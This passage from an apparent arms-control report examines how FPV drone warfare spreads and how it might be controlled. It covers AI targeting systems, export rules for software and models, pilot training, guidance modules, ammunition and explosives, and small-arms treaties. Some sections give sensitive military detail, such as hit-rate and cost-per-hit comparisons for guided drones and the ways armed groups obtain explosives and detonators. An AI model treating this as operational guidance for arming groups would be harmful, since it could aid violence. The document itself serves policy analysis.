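Computing power was another constraint, because video has 30 or more frames a second and analysing all of them would take too much of it. Ukraine therefore reserves automated analysis of recorded footage for the images that people find hardest to interpret, such as those taken from high altitude. When CSIS studied the system, human operators still did most of the work of classifying and recording what appeared in live video.

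AI can save much of the labour in some of these tasks. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian company whose software transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and extracts names and places, told CSIS that it reduces the human work by 99%. The American Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, displays satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and highlights possible targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of Maven by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that about 20 people in an American army corps using the system could do work comparable to that of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the 20 people depended on American satellites, aircraft and networks, which do not come with the software.

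Israel's targeting systems depend on surveillance of a population. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. On either account, the software would be of little use to a buyer who lacked similar data on people's phones and movements.

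Armed groups have less need for such systems because a commander with a few drones can watch the video directly. CSIS notes that Ukrainian soldiers shared sightings of Russian equipment through Signal and other messaging apps in 2022, and many still do. Armed groups can use the same apps for free.

### Contracts and copies

Because of these requirements, governments have mainly acquired AI targeting systems by contracting with companies or building their own. NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. Like a Soviet rifle licence, such a contract can let the supplier limit how the customer uses the product. It can be easier to enforce, because a company that runs the service on its own computers can close the customer's account, whereas the Soviet Union could not shut down a Bulgarian rifle factory.

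In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by Unit 8200, the signals intelligence agency within Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and its partners had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that the recordings had helped in preparing air strikes. By the time Microsoft acted, according to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the data. Microsoft could withdraw its services, but it had no control over the data, and the unit had other places to store it.

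Suppliers can also cut off sensor feeds. In March 2025 the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a service that supplies American commercial satellite images. Ukraine still had Delta and its own drones and staff, but it lost a source of information it could not quickly replace. An ally with fewer sensors of its own would have lost much more.

A supplier loses this control when the customer has a copy of the software on its own computers. The supplier can still refuse updates and support, which will matter after a few months, but the program keeps running. Governments that fear being cut off have good reason to insist on local copies, and the richest customers are the most likely to get them. Withdrawing access therefore works best against small and dependent customers, as Soviet licence terms did.

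Ukraine lets vetted developers train their models on footage chosen to match their drone's camera and altitude, but the footage stays inside the ministry's protected computing environment. Developers can take the trained models out. Every drone they sell then contains some of what the model learned from the footage, and Ukrainian guidance companies now want foreign customers. To control where that knowledge goes, the Ukrainian government has to use export licences and the terms it sets for developers.

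### Export rules for software and AI

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states have joined since 1996, is the main international agreement on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members agree on lists of goods, software and technology to control, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The lists cover military drones and software and know-how specially designed for them. In 2006 the members adopted recommendations on "intangible transfers", which include sending technology by email or download and passing it on in person. An exporter can therefore need a licence to send a guidance program over the internet, just as it would to ship guidance modules.

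Such rules are difficult to enforce because no customs officer sees the transfer. Governments depend on companies to apply for licences, keep records and check their customers. An established company could lose investors and government contracts by breaking the law, but a programmer who sends a file to a friend in an armed group mainly risks being found out later.

The arrangement also has two large gaps. First, China and Iran are not members, but Russia is, and it can block changes to the lists because decisions require consensus. Second, the lists deliberately exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that anyone may pass them on without restriction. This exemption protects research and publishing, but it also covers the open-source autopilots and vision software that Ukrainian modules rely on.

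The United States briefly tried to control AI models directly. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export closed models, those whose trained parameters the developer had not published, if their training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The government withdrew the rule that May. It would hardly have affected drones, because training a small recognition model for a cheap camera board probably takes less than a millionth of that computation. Rules aimed at the most advanced AI will not cover terminal guidance, although they could affect the large models that analyse intelligence at a headquarters.

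China proposed the newest rules on 16 October 2026. The draft would control exports of 23 AI technologies, some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

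Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a copy of a restricted model abroad, but foreign customers could still use the model, hosted by the supplier, through a website, an app or a programming interface. This distinction makes sense for limiting proliferation, because the supplier can end access to a hosted model at any time but cannot recall a copy. The safeguard is incomplete, however, because a foreign headquarters could use a hosted model to analyse intelligence for as long as the supplier allowed it.

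The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The exemption is hard to avoid because a licence requirement cannot remove files from computers in other countries. But it would leave most of what a small team needs to start work on terminal guidance uncontrolled. Drone makers have to keep buying Chinese magnets and motors, so China can cut off their supply, but no government can do the same with software that has already been published.

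## Control of training

Lack of training did little to limit the spread of the AK-type rifle. A new user has to learn to load it, work the safety lever, aim and keep it reasonably clean. Soviet schools taught teenagers to take the rifle apart and put it back together. P. W. Singer reported in *Children at War* (2005) that child soldiers usually learned to use one in about half an hour. Once a guerrilla group had the rifles, a government would have delayed it very little by refusing to send instructors.

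Fighting well with a rifle takes much longer to learn than firing one. The American political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that soldiers survive modern firepower by using cover, spreading out and firing to pin the enemy down while others move. Getting rifles does not give a group these skills. C. J. Chivers, reporting from Afghanistan in 2010, described Taliban riflemen who often missed. He thought the reasons included poor training, worn rifles and old ammunition. Poor training limited what armed groups could do against a competent army, but bad marksmanship matters much less against unarmed people, and these groups could still control a road or terrorise a village.

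### What a drone pilot has to learn

An FPV drone is much harder for a beginner to fly than a consumer quadcopter, which steadies itself. Ukrainian soldiers call one such quadcopter, the DJI Mavic, the "iPhone of drones", according to CSIS. An FPV pilot has to control the drone's tilt, rotation and power by hand throughout the flight. The signal can lag by two or three seconds, hills can block it, and a target crossing the drone's path needs constant correction. Ukrainian operators gave CSIS hit rates that were about three times as high for highly skilled pilots as for average ones.

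Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, tried to estimate how much preparation armed groups need. They collected 245 drone incidents in West Africa and neighbouring Cameroon between September 2023 and July 2026. They then worked backwards from selected attacks, using Ukrainian training data adjusted for heat, dust, the lack of simulators and other local conditions. They estimated that JNIM needed about three months to prepare its first attack and about 14 months to prepare its cross-border drone-and-ground assault in June 2025.

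Their largest estimate is for the March 2026 attack by the FLA, the Tuareg-led separatists, on a military camp at Gao airport. Eighteen pilots flew about 25 drones. By this method, training the pilots took roughly 8,600 hours and 180 practice drones. Each pilot therefore needed ten drones and about 480 hours, or three months of full-time work.

Nobody observed this training, and the model may overestimate the training needed for the simpler attacks, such as JNIM's two duds of 2023. Long training did not guarantee success. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones at Gao, and satellite images from the next day showed no major damage.

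Lyammouri and Milnes also found that the share of attacks by pilots with only basic skills fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. They conclude that the shortage of drones that Milnes described in Morocco probably now limits the groups more than a shortage of skill does. But training adds to that shortage, since they estimate that the FLA used about seven times as many drones in training as it flew at Gao. They also think a shortage of operators helps explain why the FLA's footage from Kidal shows only four FPV strikes.

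### Ukrainian instructors and the Malian separatists

Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, the FLA's spokesman, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained its members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. The group made its first one-way attacks about ten months later, in July 2024. Its pilots may have spent those months practising, which would make the course only a small part of their training, or the group may have spent much of that time looking for drones.

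In September 2024, Ramadane described cooperation with Ukraine as "in its first phase" and asked for arms, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Targets Russian Forces in Sahel*. This earlier statement does not fit well with the account of a training course a year before it, but it does not rule the course out.

Ukrainian officials have contradicted one another. Shortly after the July 2024 battle, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said that armed groups in Mali had received "all the necessary information they needed" for the attack, and Mali cut diplomatic ties (ABC News' *Mali cuts diplomatic ties with Ukraine*). Le Monde later reported that rebels had gone to Ukraine to learn to make and fly small explosive drones, and that Ukrainian instructors had gone to the Sahel. On 14 October the foreign ministry denied supplying the rebels with drones, according to Euromaidan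 Press (2024). That denial was mainly about equipment, but on 2 November 2026 the ministry more broadly rejected accusations that Ukraine "supports illegal armed groups".

CNN's *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing on two Ukrainians deployed in Mali and a source in Ukrainian military intelligence. It reports that about 15 Ukrainian specialists were working with the FLA. One of them watches the rebels' drone video over the internet, tells them by radio where to fly, and reviews every mission with them afterwards. The intelligence source said Ukraine was turning its drone experience into "a foreign policy tool".

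The FLA denies that Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations, which is hard to reconcile with CNN's account. *Ukraine Allegedly Supporting Mali Militia* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the German broadcaster DW had not verified CNN's report and that Ukraine has not confirmed a specific operation. But people on both the Ukrainian and separatist sides have described some form of help, so Ukrainians probably did train the separatists. It is less certain how many instructors there were and how far they directed the fighting.

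Live coaching makes training harder to limit, because a group can attack before its pilots are fully trained. An experienced pilot can correct a beginner's mistakes during the attack.

Ukrainian methods may also have reached groups that the Ukrainians did not intend to teach. According to Le Point, Milnes told the conference in Morocco that these methods had spread from the FLA to other armed groups in the region, though it is unclear whether JNIM was one of them. AFP's *From Donbas to the desert* (2025) describes the rebels using inflatable decoy vehicles, another tactic they had learnt from Ukrainian intelligence.

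### Islamic State's thirteen trainers

Armed groups also train one another. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) cites information from member states that 13 Islamic State trainers had reached the Lake Chad basin from the Middle East by late 2024. They helped the group's West Africa Province to acquire, assemble and use drones. In late December the affiliate used drones carrying grenades to attack military camps in north-eastern Nigeria. These were its first armed drone attacks, and the UN experts call them rudimentary.

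The timing supports the member states' view that the trainers made the difference. But the affiliate also used reconnaissance drones, and dropping a grenade from a quadcopter takes far less skill than flying an FPV drone. The results have been modest for a group of 8,000 to 12,000 members, with only 15 attacks by late 2026.

### How guidance software replaces skill

Guidance software takes over the part of the flight that beginners find hardest. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the strike success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It also reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. The low end matches Singer's estimate of how long a child needs to learn to use a Kalashnikov. With the modules now in use, though, a person still has to fly the drone to the area and find the target.

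The success rates come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. The figures are more credible than one company's advertising because several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. But CSIS did not run a trial comparing similar pilots attacking similar targets, and some interviewees sell these systems. The best units may have received the software first, or used it against easier targets.

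Success was also loosely defined. Operators expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it would probably hit a tank but might miss the weak point in its armour. The figures cover the war up to about the end of 2024, and both sides have changed their jammers and decoys since then. A front-line pilot reported 50% for the TFL-1, which is another reason to treat 70–80% as optimistic.

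CSIS summarises the improvement as three to four times more successful strikes, but its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. Even the low end would matter a great deal to an armed group, because software helps weak pilots most. A system that succeeds 75% of the time would give five times as many hits to a pilot who now succeeds 15% of the time, but not quite twice as many to one who succeeds 40%. The group would also lose fewer drones in training, which would ease the shortage that Lyammouri and Milnes consider the main constraint.

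Lyammouri and Milnes describe FLA operators "adjusting the lock" to hit a target again as it moves for cover, and take this as a sign of great skill. But analysts cannot rule out guidance software from video alone, so some of the pilots' apparent improvement may come from better equipment.

### The cost of a hit

The average cost of a hit is the price of the drone divided by the share of drones that hit. In the table, the drone costs $500 and guidance adds $50. The success rates come from CSIS, except the last, which is the front-line pilot's rate for the TFL-1.

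| Drone and pilot | Price | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drone, average pilot | $500 | 15% | about $3,300 |
| Ordinary drone, highly skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| Guided drone, CSIS rate | $550 | 75% | about $730 |
| Guided drone, front-line rate | $550 | 50% | $1,100 |

Guidance cuts an average pilot's cost per hit by more than three quarters at the CSIS rate and by two thirds at the front-line rate. A group with excellent pilots would save only 12% at the front-line rate, so it has much less reason to adopt guidance.

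This calculation leaves out explosives, radios, reconnaissance and the danger to the crew. Most of these recur with every attempt, so including them would favour the guided drone even more. It also leaves out training. If a pilot loses ten $500 drones in practice and then flies 30 attacks at a 15% success rate, practice adds about $1,100 to the cost of each hit.

Other factors left out of the calculation favour the ordinary drone. A skilled pilot can aim for the weakest part of a vehicle, whereas a guided drone may need a second hit to destroy it. The guided drone's success rate will fall if the enemy learns to confuse its software. The calculation also assumes that a group can buy guidance modules at the Ukrainian price, but a smuggler would probably charge more.

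### Limits on military assistance

A government can control training most easily when its own soldiers or companies provide it. American export rules treat military training of foreign forces as a "defense service" that needs a licence, even if no weapon changes hands. The rules cover informal instruction and correspondence courses, so they should also apply to an American who coaches a foreign pilot over a video link.

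International law also restricts governments themselves. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by training, arming and financing the Contra rebels. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The rule gives Mali a legal argument against Ukraine if the reports of training are true, but no practical way to stop the training.

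Ukraine has strong reasons to keep training others. CNN reports that Ukraine sent experts to at least five Middle Eastern countries in 2026 to show local forces how to shoot down Shaheds, and received security agreements and promises of ammunition in return. The governments that pay for Ukraine's drones could make their aid conditional on Ukraine not training armed groups, but they may not want to, since the FLA is fighting Russian troops.

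### Sanctions on technical help

The UN sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State ban military training and technical advice as well as weapons. In mid-2025 they covered 254 people and 89 organisations, including JNIM and Islamic State's West Africa Province. The separatist FLA fights alongside JNIM but belongs to neither network, so training it does not automatically break these sanctions.

The sanctions did not keep the 13 trainers out of the Lake Chad basin. A travel ban applies only to people the UN has listed by name, and since 2022 the monitoring team's reports have mentioned 123 people and organisations of concern that were not on the list. In the first half of 2025, the team received no reports of listed people trying to travel or of states stopping them, apart from trips by two leaders of Syria's interim government. Few others may have tried, or states may have failed to notice or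 report them.

A broad ban can also affect training that some governments want to provide, as in Syria. The group that led Syria's interim government had been under UN sanctions, and by mid-2025 there were reports of foreign military training and consultancy for the new army. The UN experts asked the sanctions committee to clarify the rules so that states would not accidentally help listed people. Narrower rules would simplify such cases, but would also make it easier to present help for an armed group as help for a government.

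### Foreign fighters and hired instructors

Security Council Resolution 2178 (2014) requires states to make it a crime to travel abroad to give or receive terrorist training. Such laws help most when police already know who the traveller is. They would probably not apply to a cartel member who reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, because enlisting in a state's army is not terrorist training. Checking volunteers' backgrounds before training them would be more useful in such cases.

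Laws against mercenaries have an even narrower reach. The UN's 1989 convention on mercenaries has fewer than 40 parties. Its definition of a mercenary requires a motive of private gain and excludes members of a country's armed forces whom that country sends on official duty. The Ukrainian operator who spoke to CNN said his superiors had ordered him to stay away from the front line, so he was probably not a mercenary under that definition.

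The end of the war in Ukraine would put more pressure on these laws, because many experienced pilots would need work. After the Soviet collapse, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar programme could offer Ukrainian and Russian pilots civilian jobs, although there are far more pilots than there were weapons scientists, and their skills are easier to teach.

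Such a programme would achieve less as guidance improves. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian company ZIR System already supplies video and written instructions with its guidance kit. A group with both might need an instructor only for the part of the flight that the kit does not guide.

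## Control of ammunition and explosives

Specialists in small arms have argued that governments unable to collect the rifles already in circulation should concentrate on cartridges, because a cartridge works only once while an AK-type rifle can serve several owners in turn. Owen Greene made this case in the introduction to Pézard and Anders's *Targeting Ammunition* (2006). The world's factories were making one to two million military small arms and light weapons a year, while a single American plant made about 1.2 billion cartridges. Fighters use ammunition so quickly that they have to keep finding more, so controlling it can limit the use of the rifles they already have.

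In March 2014, three months into a civil war, South Sudan's army asked Uganda to sign the import papers for 10,000 AK-type rifles and 5 million cartridges, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Weapon Supplies into South Sudan's Civil War* (2018). That is 500 cartridges per rifle, or about 17 full magazines, so the army would need more cartridges long before it needed more rifles.

### What armed groups did when they ran short

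A rifle fires only the cartridge it was designed for. Small Arms Survey's *Rounding out the Gun* (2005) describes mutineers in the Central African Republic who seized M16 and Galil rifles from Zairean forces in 1996–97. They could not find the right cartridges, so they threw the rifles into the Ubangi River. In Papua New Guinea, AK-type rifles had little value because only NATO-calibre ammunition was available.

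Other groups adapted to ammunition shortages. Malian rebels in the early 1990s preferred weapons that fired the Malian army's cartridges, because the army was their main source of ammunition. When they ran low, they sent only their best shooters on missions, with orders to bring back more. A fighter who wasted ammunition by firing into the air might have his head shaved. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge still had enough guns after China withdrew its support, but limited each attacker to 60 cartridges.

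Shortages therefore made these groups shoot less and choose targets more carefully, but did not stop them from fighting. Former rebels in Mali and Uganda told researchers that their groups usually responded by attacking a government arsenal. The opposition in Tajikistan also took hostages to get ammunition. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers with few cartridges saved them for the men they considered most threatening and used machetes on others. Oxfam's *Ammunition* argues that a shortage of bullets can reduce fighting or even stop it. There is good evidence that shortages reduce fighting, but no shortage ended a war by itself in these cases.

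The evidence from South Sudan includes physical evidence as well as interviews. The main opposition force approached arms dealers in the Canary and Balearic Islands in 2014 without success, and large overland deliveries from Sudan ended in mid-2015. It then relied increasingly on what it could capture. Excluding two large seizures that almost certainly came from Sudan, at least a third of the opposition's ammunition matched government stocks. Two smaller groups in the west were worse off. The army captured 15 weapons from them in January 2016, and none was an AK-type rifle. More than half of the 12 rifle cartridges showed signs of having been refilled after use. The sample is tiny, but it is consistent with groups that kept fighting while short of ammunition.

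Governments sometimes supply illegal ammunition themselves. In 2008 the Small Arms Survey compared more than 3,000 samples of ammunition from Turkana North, a district of Kenya, and from neighbouring parts of Sudan and Uganda. Kenyan police were supplying almost half of the illegal ammunition in the district, apparently so that herders could defend themselves against rivals across the border. The study concluded that restricting supply would not solve the problem unless the state also protected these communities.

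### New cartridges in embargoed wars

Most cartridges carry codes for the factory and year of manufacture, so investigators can often tell how recently a group received supplies. Small Arms Survey's *Across Conflict Zones* (2014) examined 560 types of ammunition from seven conflict areas, including Somalia and Sudan's Darfur region, both under UN arms embargoes. More than half of the types dated from before 1990, but 29 had been made no more than two years before researchers found them, 24 of them in Sudan or China. The study counted types rather than cartridges, so it does not show how much of the ammunition fired was new.

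In December 2014 investigators examined weapons and ammunition that South Sudan's army had taken from the rebels. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons and ammunition airdropped to SPLA iO forces in South Sudan* (2015) reports that the damage indicated they had been dropped from aircraft, and that they were identical to items Sudan had airdropped earlier. One of the investigators told The Niles that some of the ammunition had been made in 2014, which suggested a direct supply line.

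The South Sudan survey also shows how quickly a war uses up old stocks. All the Chinese ammunition that Conflict Armament Research found there in mid-2014 had been made before 2013. By 2017, Chinese cartridges from 2013 and 2014 made up 96% of what it documented, though its teams had moved to other parts of the country, which may explain some of the change. The investigators found no strong evidence of new Chinese deliveries after mid-2014, so fighters were still using those shipments three years later. The UN did not impose an embargo until July 2018. An embargo that follows a large delivery may take years to have much effect.

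Arms dealers can also evade an embargo with false paperwork. *Sustaining the Conflict* (Pézard 2007) describes how the dealer Leonid Minin helped arrange a shipment of 5 million cartridges, weighing 113 tons, from Ukraine to Côte d'Ivoire on a certificate signed by Côte d'Ivoire's ruler. The cartridges then went on to Liberia, which was under a UN embargo. A cargo that size is harder to hide than a box of drone motors, but the government's signature made it look legal.

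Amnesty International's *New Weapons Fuelling the Sudan Conflict* (2024) identified recently made or transferred small arms and ammunition from countries including Serbia, Yemen and China in Sudan's current war. Trade data showed exports to Sudan of hundreds of thousands of blank-firing guns and millions of blank cartridges. Amnesty believes people there are converting them into lethal weapons in large numbers.

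### Why the control stayed weak

Cartridges are simple for a state to make but harder for a workshop. By 2003, 76 countries had producers of small-calibre ammunition. Most were assembly plants that bought some components. Fewer companies made primers, the small explosive caps that ignite the powder, than any other component. Primers are therefore a possible point of control, but restricting them could create new suppliers. Iran, Pakistan and South Africa began making ammunition because of embargoes against them, and later looked for export customers.

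Countries that export ammunition factories can set limits on them. In 2004, Belgium refused a licence for a production line in Tanzania, fearing that the cartridges would reach nearby wars. It approved the project a year later on conditions that included distinctive markings. A Belgian-built plant in Kenya posed less risk because it did not make the standard cartridge for the AK, the region's most common weapon of war.

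Old stocks weakened controls even more than new factories did. Well-stored cartridges can last 50 years or longer. In the early 2000s Ukraine estimated that it held 2.5 million tonnes of ammunition of all kinds. If only 1% of that was rifle cartridges as heavy as those in Minin's shipment, Ukraine had over a billion of them. Gobinet and Gramizzi's *Scraping the Barrel* explains that the surplus trade gives buyers cheap rounds that fit their weapons and earns sellers money from ageing stock.

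Diverted ammunition is hard to trace because it is marked inconsistently. Factories number each production lot, but a lot usually contains between 250,000 and a million cartridges, and the number is often only on the box. In 2002 police in Rio de Janeiro seized Brazilian cartridges in their original boxes and traced them to an export to Paraguay. Under pressure from Brazil, Paraguay then dropped a law that had let foreign tourists buy guns and ammunition. Without the boxes, police could probably have traced the cartridges only to the factory. The 2014 study found cartridges with no marks in six of the seven conflict areas it covered.

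### The 2023 Global Framework

Ammunition got little attention in UN agreements on small arms, partly because of a dispute about explosives. In an expert group in the late 1990s, Colombia and Mexico wanted to include explosives, while China, Russia, the United States and several EU members objected. Greene recounts that delegates avoided even the word "ammunition" because they feared somebody would want to add "and explosives". The group's report became the basis for the UN's 2001 programme against the illicit small arms trade, which does not mention ammunition.

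A few states kept blocking discussion of ammunition for years. Bjertén writes in *The First Meeting of a New Global Framework on Ammunition* (2025) that frustration with these states led other governments to start separate talks. In 2023 UN members adopted the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management. It has 15 objectives and 85 measures, which cover ammunition of every size from manufacture to disposal (UNODA, *Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management*, 2024). Unlike the Arms Trade Treaty, the framework is only a political commitment. It also aims to prevent accidental explosions at depots, which have happened in more than 100 states in the past four decades.

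Progress since then has been mostly procedural. According to the United Nations' *Draft report of the Preparatory Meeting of States on the Global Framework* (2025), states met in June 2025 to discuss how to put the framework into effect and to prepare for a full meeting in 2027. Russia dissociated itself from the outcome. The meeting encouraged governments to submit a first overview in 2026, and regular reports, also voluntary, will begin in 2028. UNODA published a guide to the reporting system in October 2026. It is therefore too early to tell whether the framework has made any depot more secure. The framework is best suited to governments that want to stop leaks but lack the money or skill, and it can do little about a government that chooses to drop ammunition to rebels in a neighbouring country.

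### Explosive charges and detonators

Anyone can buy most of the parts of a small armed drone, but ordinary shops do not sell the explosive charge or the detonator. Explosives therefore look like a better point of control than motors or circuit boards.

Armed groups can make their own explosives, but these are less reliable than factory-made munitions, as JNIM's two devices that failed to explode in 2023 suggest. Weak explosives are also a greater handicap on a small drone than in a lorry, because the drone cannot carry much extra weight to compensate. Still, a crude charge can kill people in the open, and at some targets most of the blast comes from explosives already stored there. In October 2017 Islamic State released footage of a munition from a drone destroying a Syrian army munitions depot. These isolated incidents are not enough to estimate a failure rate for homemade or factory-made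 explosives.

Armed groups can often get military munitions anyway, by looting depots, as in Albania, or collecting them from battlefields, as in Ukraine. Drone attacks also require very little explosive. If JNIM used two kilograms in each of its roughly 13 drone attacks a month, it would need about 300 kilograms a year, which one raid on a barracks might provide.

Detonators are hard to make well, but mines and quarries use them in large numbers. In 2016 Conflict Armament Research reported that Islamic State's bomb-makers had used Indian detonators, which the manufacturers had exported to Lebanon and Turkey under government licences. Electronic parts are also diverted after lawful sales. But many countries require a licence for detonators, so there are fewer sellers to check than for electronic parts, and better records of what they sold.

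Controls on explosives should work best against criminal groups in countries at peace. The Sicilian mafia, for example, could buy a drone far more easily than it could buy mines to drop from it.

Much of the necessary law already exists, and it applies whether or not the explosive is meant for a drone. The EU requires manufacturers to mark civilian explosives and detonators with a unique code, and companies to keep records for ten years. It also restricts sales to the public of some chemicals used to make explosives. The 1997 Inter-American Convention on illicit firearms also covers explosives. A 1991 international convention requires manufacturers to add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives, which helps airport security find a bomb but does not identify who lost the explosive. UN transport rules, which many states have made law, treat ammunition as dangerous goods that need special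 packaging and labels.

The main gap is military stocks. The EU's marking rules exempt explosives for armed forces or police, and these explosives include the reliable munitions that armed groups most want. The Global Framework covers military ammunition, but its measures are voluntary.

### The drone as ammunition

A one-way attack drone is a kind of ammunition, since each attack uses one up. A group that depends on such drones needs steady resupply, just as riflemen need cartridges. Drones are in one respect easier to control than cartridges, which can be stored in a depot for 50 years. A small drone's battery fails much sooner, so a group that lost its suppliers would feel the effects within months or a few years. The drop in drone strikes by Myanmar's resistance is consistent with this, although the army's jammers also contributed.

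In other respects, resupply is harder to control for drones than for small arms. A rifle is useless without cartridges of the right calibre, but a drone builder who cannot get one motor or battery can often adapt the design to another.

Terminal guidance also reduces the number of drones a group needs. At the hit rates reported for average pilots with ordinary drones and for drones with the TFL-1 module, a group that added guidance could lose more than two thirds of its drone supply and still hit as many targets as before.

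Drones that drop bombs and return are more like rifles, because the group keeps the drone and uses up the munitions. JNIM has mostly used drones this way. Against such groups, securing grenades and mortar shells matters more than restricting drones.

Neither control would stop an army for long, because a government at war can build factories or get explosives from allies. The industrial demand would still be serious. If each of the 4.5 million drones forecast for Ukraine in 2025 carried one kilogram of explosive, they would need 4,500 tonnes, about as much as 450,000 large artillery shells contain. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and did not order a new plant until 2024.

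Control over resupply is most useful to governments that provide long-range drones to others. A client that cannot build its own has to keep asking for more, so the supplier can end a campaign by stopping deliveries. The Soviet Union had much less leverage over the groups it armed with rifles, because they could get cartridges from other governments or capture them from their enemies.

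## Marking, tracing and treaties

Governments agreed on the first worldwide rules for small arms in 2001, 52 years after the Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov. If factories have made about a million AK-type rifles a year since 2001, some 60 million of the 76 million produced by 2015 already existed by then. The rules came too late to affect how the rifle first spread, and they mostly deal with what happens to weapons after governments have made them.

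### Four agreements on small arms

| Agreement | Year | Legal force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Programme of Action | 2001 | Political commitment | Control manufacture and exports, secure stockpiles, destroy surplus weapons |
| Firearms Protocol | 2001 | Binding on parties | Make illicit manufacture and trafficking crimes, license exports, mark guns |
| International Tracing Instrument | 2005 | Political commitment | Mark every weapon, keep records, answer tracing requests |
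| Arms Trade Treaty | 2013 | Binding on parties | Assess the risks of each export and refuse the worst |

The Programme of Action has the broadest scope, but it is not legally binding. African governments wanted it to forbid arms transfers to armed groups. The United States refused, and the conference dropped the clause.

The Firearms Protocol supplements the UN convention against organised crime. Its parties must punish people who make or traffic guns without authorisation or who remove a gun's markings, and must keep records for at least ten years. However, it exempts transactions between states, which is how most AK-type rifles first crossed a border. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined.

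To help investigators trace weapons, the tracing instrument requires states to mark each one with its manufacturer, country of manufacture and serial number, according to Small Arms Survey's *Documenting Small Arms and Light Weapons*. If possible, states should also mark imported weapons with the country and year of import. They must keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records, such as those on imports and exports, for at least 20.

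The Arms Trade Treaty requires parties to refuse exports that would break a UN arms embargo, or that they know would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, they must weigh the risk of serious abuses and take measures against diversion. The treaty does not prohibit supplying armed groups as such, which was one of India's reasons for abstaining in the UN General Assembly vote. China joined in 2020. Russia never signed, and the United States, which signed in 2013, announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

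### How a trace works, and what the rules have achieved

An investigator first identifies the weapon from its shape and markings, then asks the country that made or imported it for help. Good records show each change of owner until the weapon left legal hands. Small Arms Survey gives an example from Mali, where Belgian anti-tank rounds suddenly appeared in early 2013. They stood out from the ammunition common in the region and suggested a leak from Libya, which later research confirmed.

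Old rifles are harder to trace. A rifle can last up to 50 years, so it may outlast its manufacturing records by 20 years and its export records by 30. The country that made it may no longer exist, as with weapons marked "Yugoslavia". Some markings are false. The guide shows a German G36 rifle with a new number engraved over the original, and warns that copies from the Khyber Pass and the Philippines may carry misleading marks.

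Tracing works better for new weapons. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research described an anti-tank weapon that had reached Islamic State in Iraq within two months of leaving a factory in the European Union. The United States had bought the weapon and supplied it to a party to the war in Syria. The trace exposed a supply route that began with two governments, but it came too late to recover the weapon.

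There is little evidence that the four agreements have reduced the number of weapons in the wrong hands. Killicoat's price data end in 2005, the year the tracing instrument was adopted, so they cannot show whether prices changed afterward. Comparing members of the Arms Trade Treaty with other countries would also be misleading, because governments that already have strict export controls find it easiest to join.

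Serbia and China had both joined the Arms Trade Treaty before Amnesty International identified recently made or transferred weapons from the two countries in Sudan's current war. Neither government necessarily broke the treaty, since another buyer may have passed the weapons on. But a binding treaty with major exporters among its members did not keep new weapons out of a war that includes Darfur, which is under a UN embargo. The agreements have probably been more useful for finding out how weapons are diverted than for preventing diversion.

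### Ginn's argument about drones

Ginn, writing for the Global Initiative (GI-TOC), argues that drones do not fit these agreements, which were drafted for durable, identifiable objects that move through military supply chains. A rifle keeps its marked receiver for decades, but a drone assembled from lawful, replaceable parts has no permanent identity.

The Arms Trade Treaty controls parts and components when an exporter sends them in a form that makes it possible to assemble one of the listed weapons. That includes a complete missile shipped in pieces, but not motors and cameras bought from separate shops. The treaty does not cover software. Large military drones fit its categories of combat aircraft and missiles reasonably well, so the gap mainly concerns small drones.

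The Firearms Protocol has a similar limit, because it covers only parts specifically designed for a firearm. A rifle barrel has hardly any other use, but the motor in an FPV drone could just as easily go into a racing drone.

Ginn proposes tracing drones by combining physical serial numbers with digital identifiers, records of firmware (the software built into a device), purchase histories and communications data. Ginn also proposes new criminal offences for illicit modification, brokering, and removing or changing a digital identifier.

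**Remote identification.** American rules have required most registered drones to broadcast an identity since 2023, and many drones in the European Union have had to do so since January 2024. The signal also gives the position of the drone and of its pilot or take-off point. Police can use it to find a careless hobbyist, but a soldier or cartel pilot has good reason not to transmit it. A drone built from parts need not contain a transmitter, and the pirated DJI app switches the signal off on factory-made drones.

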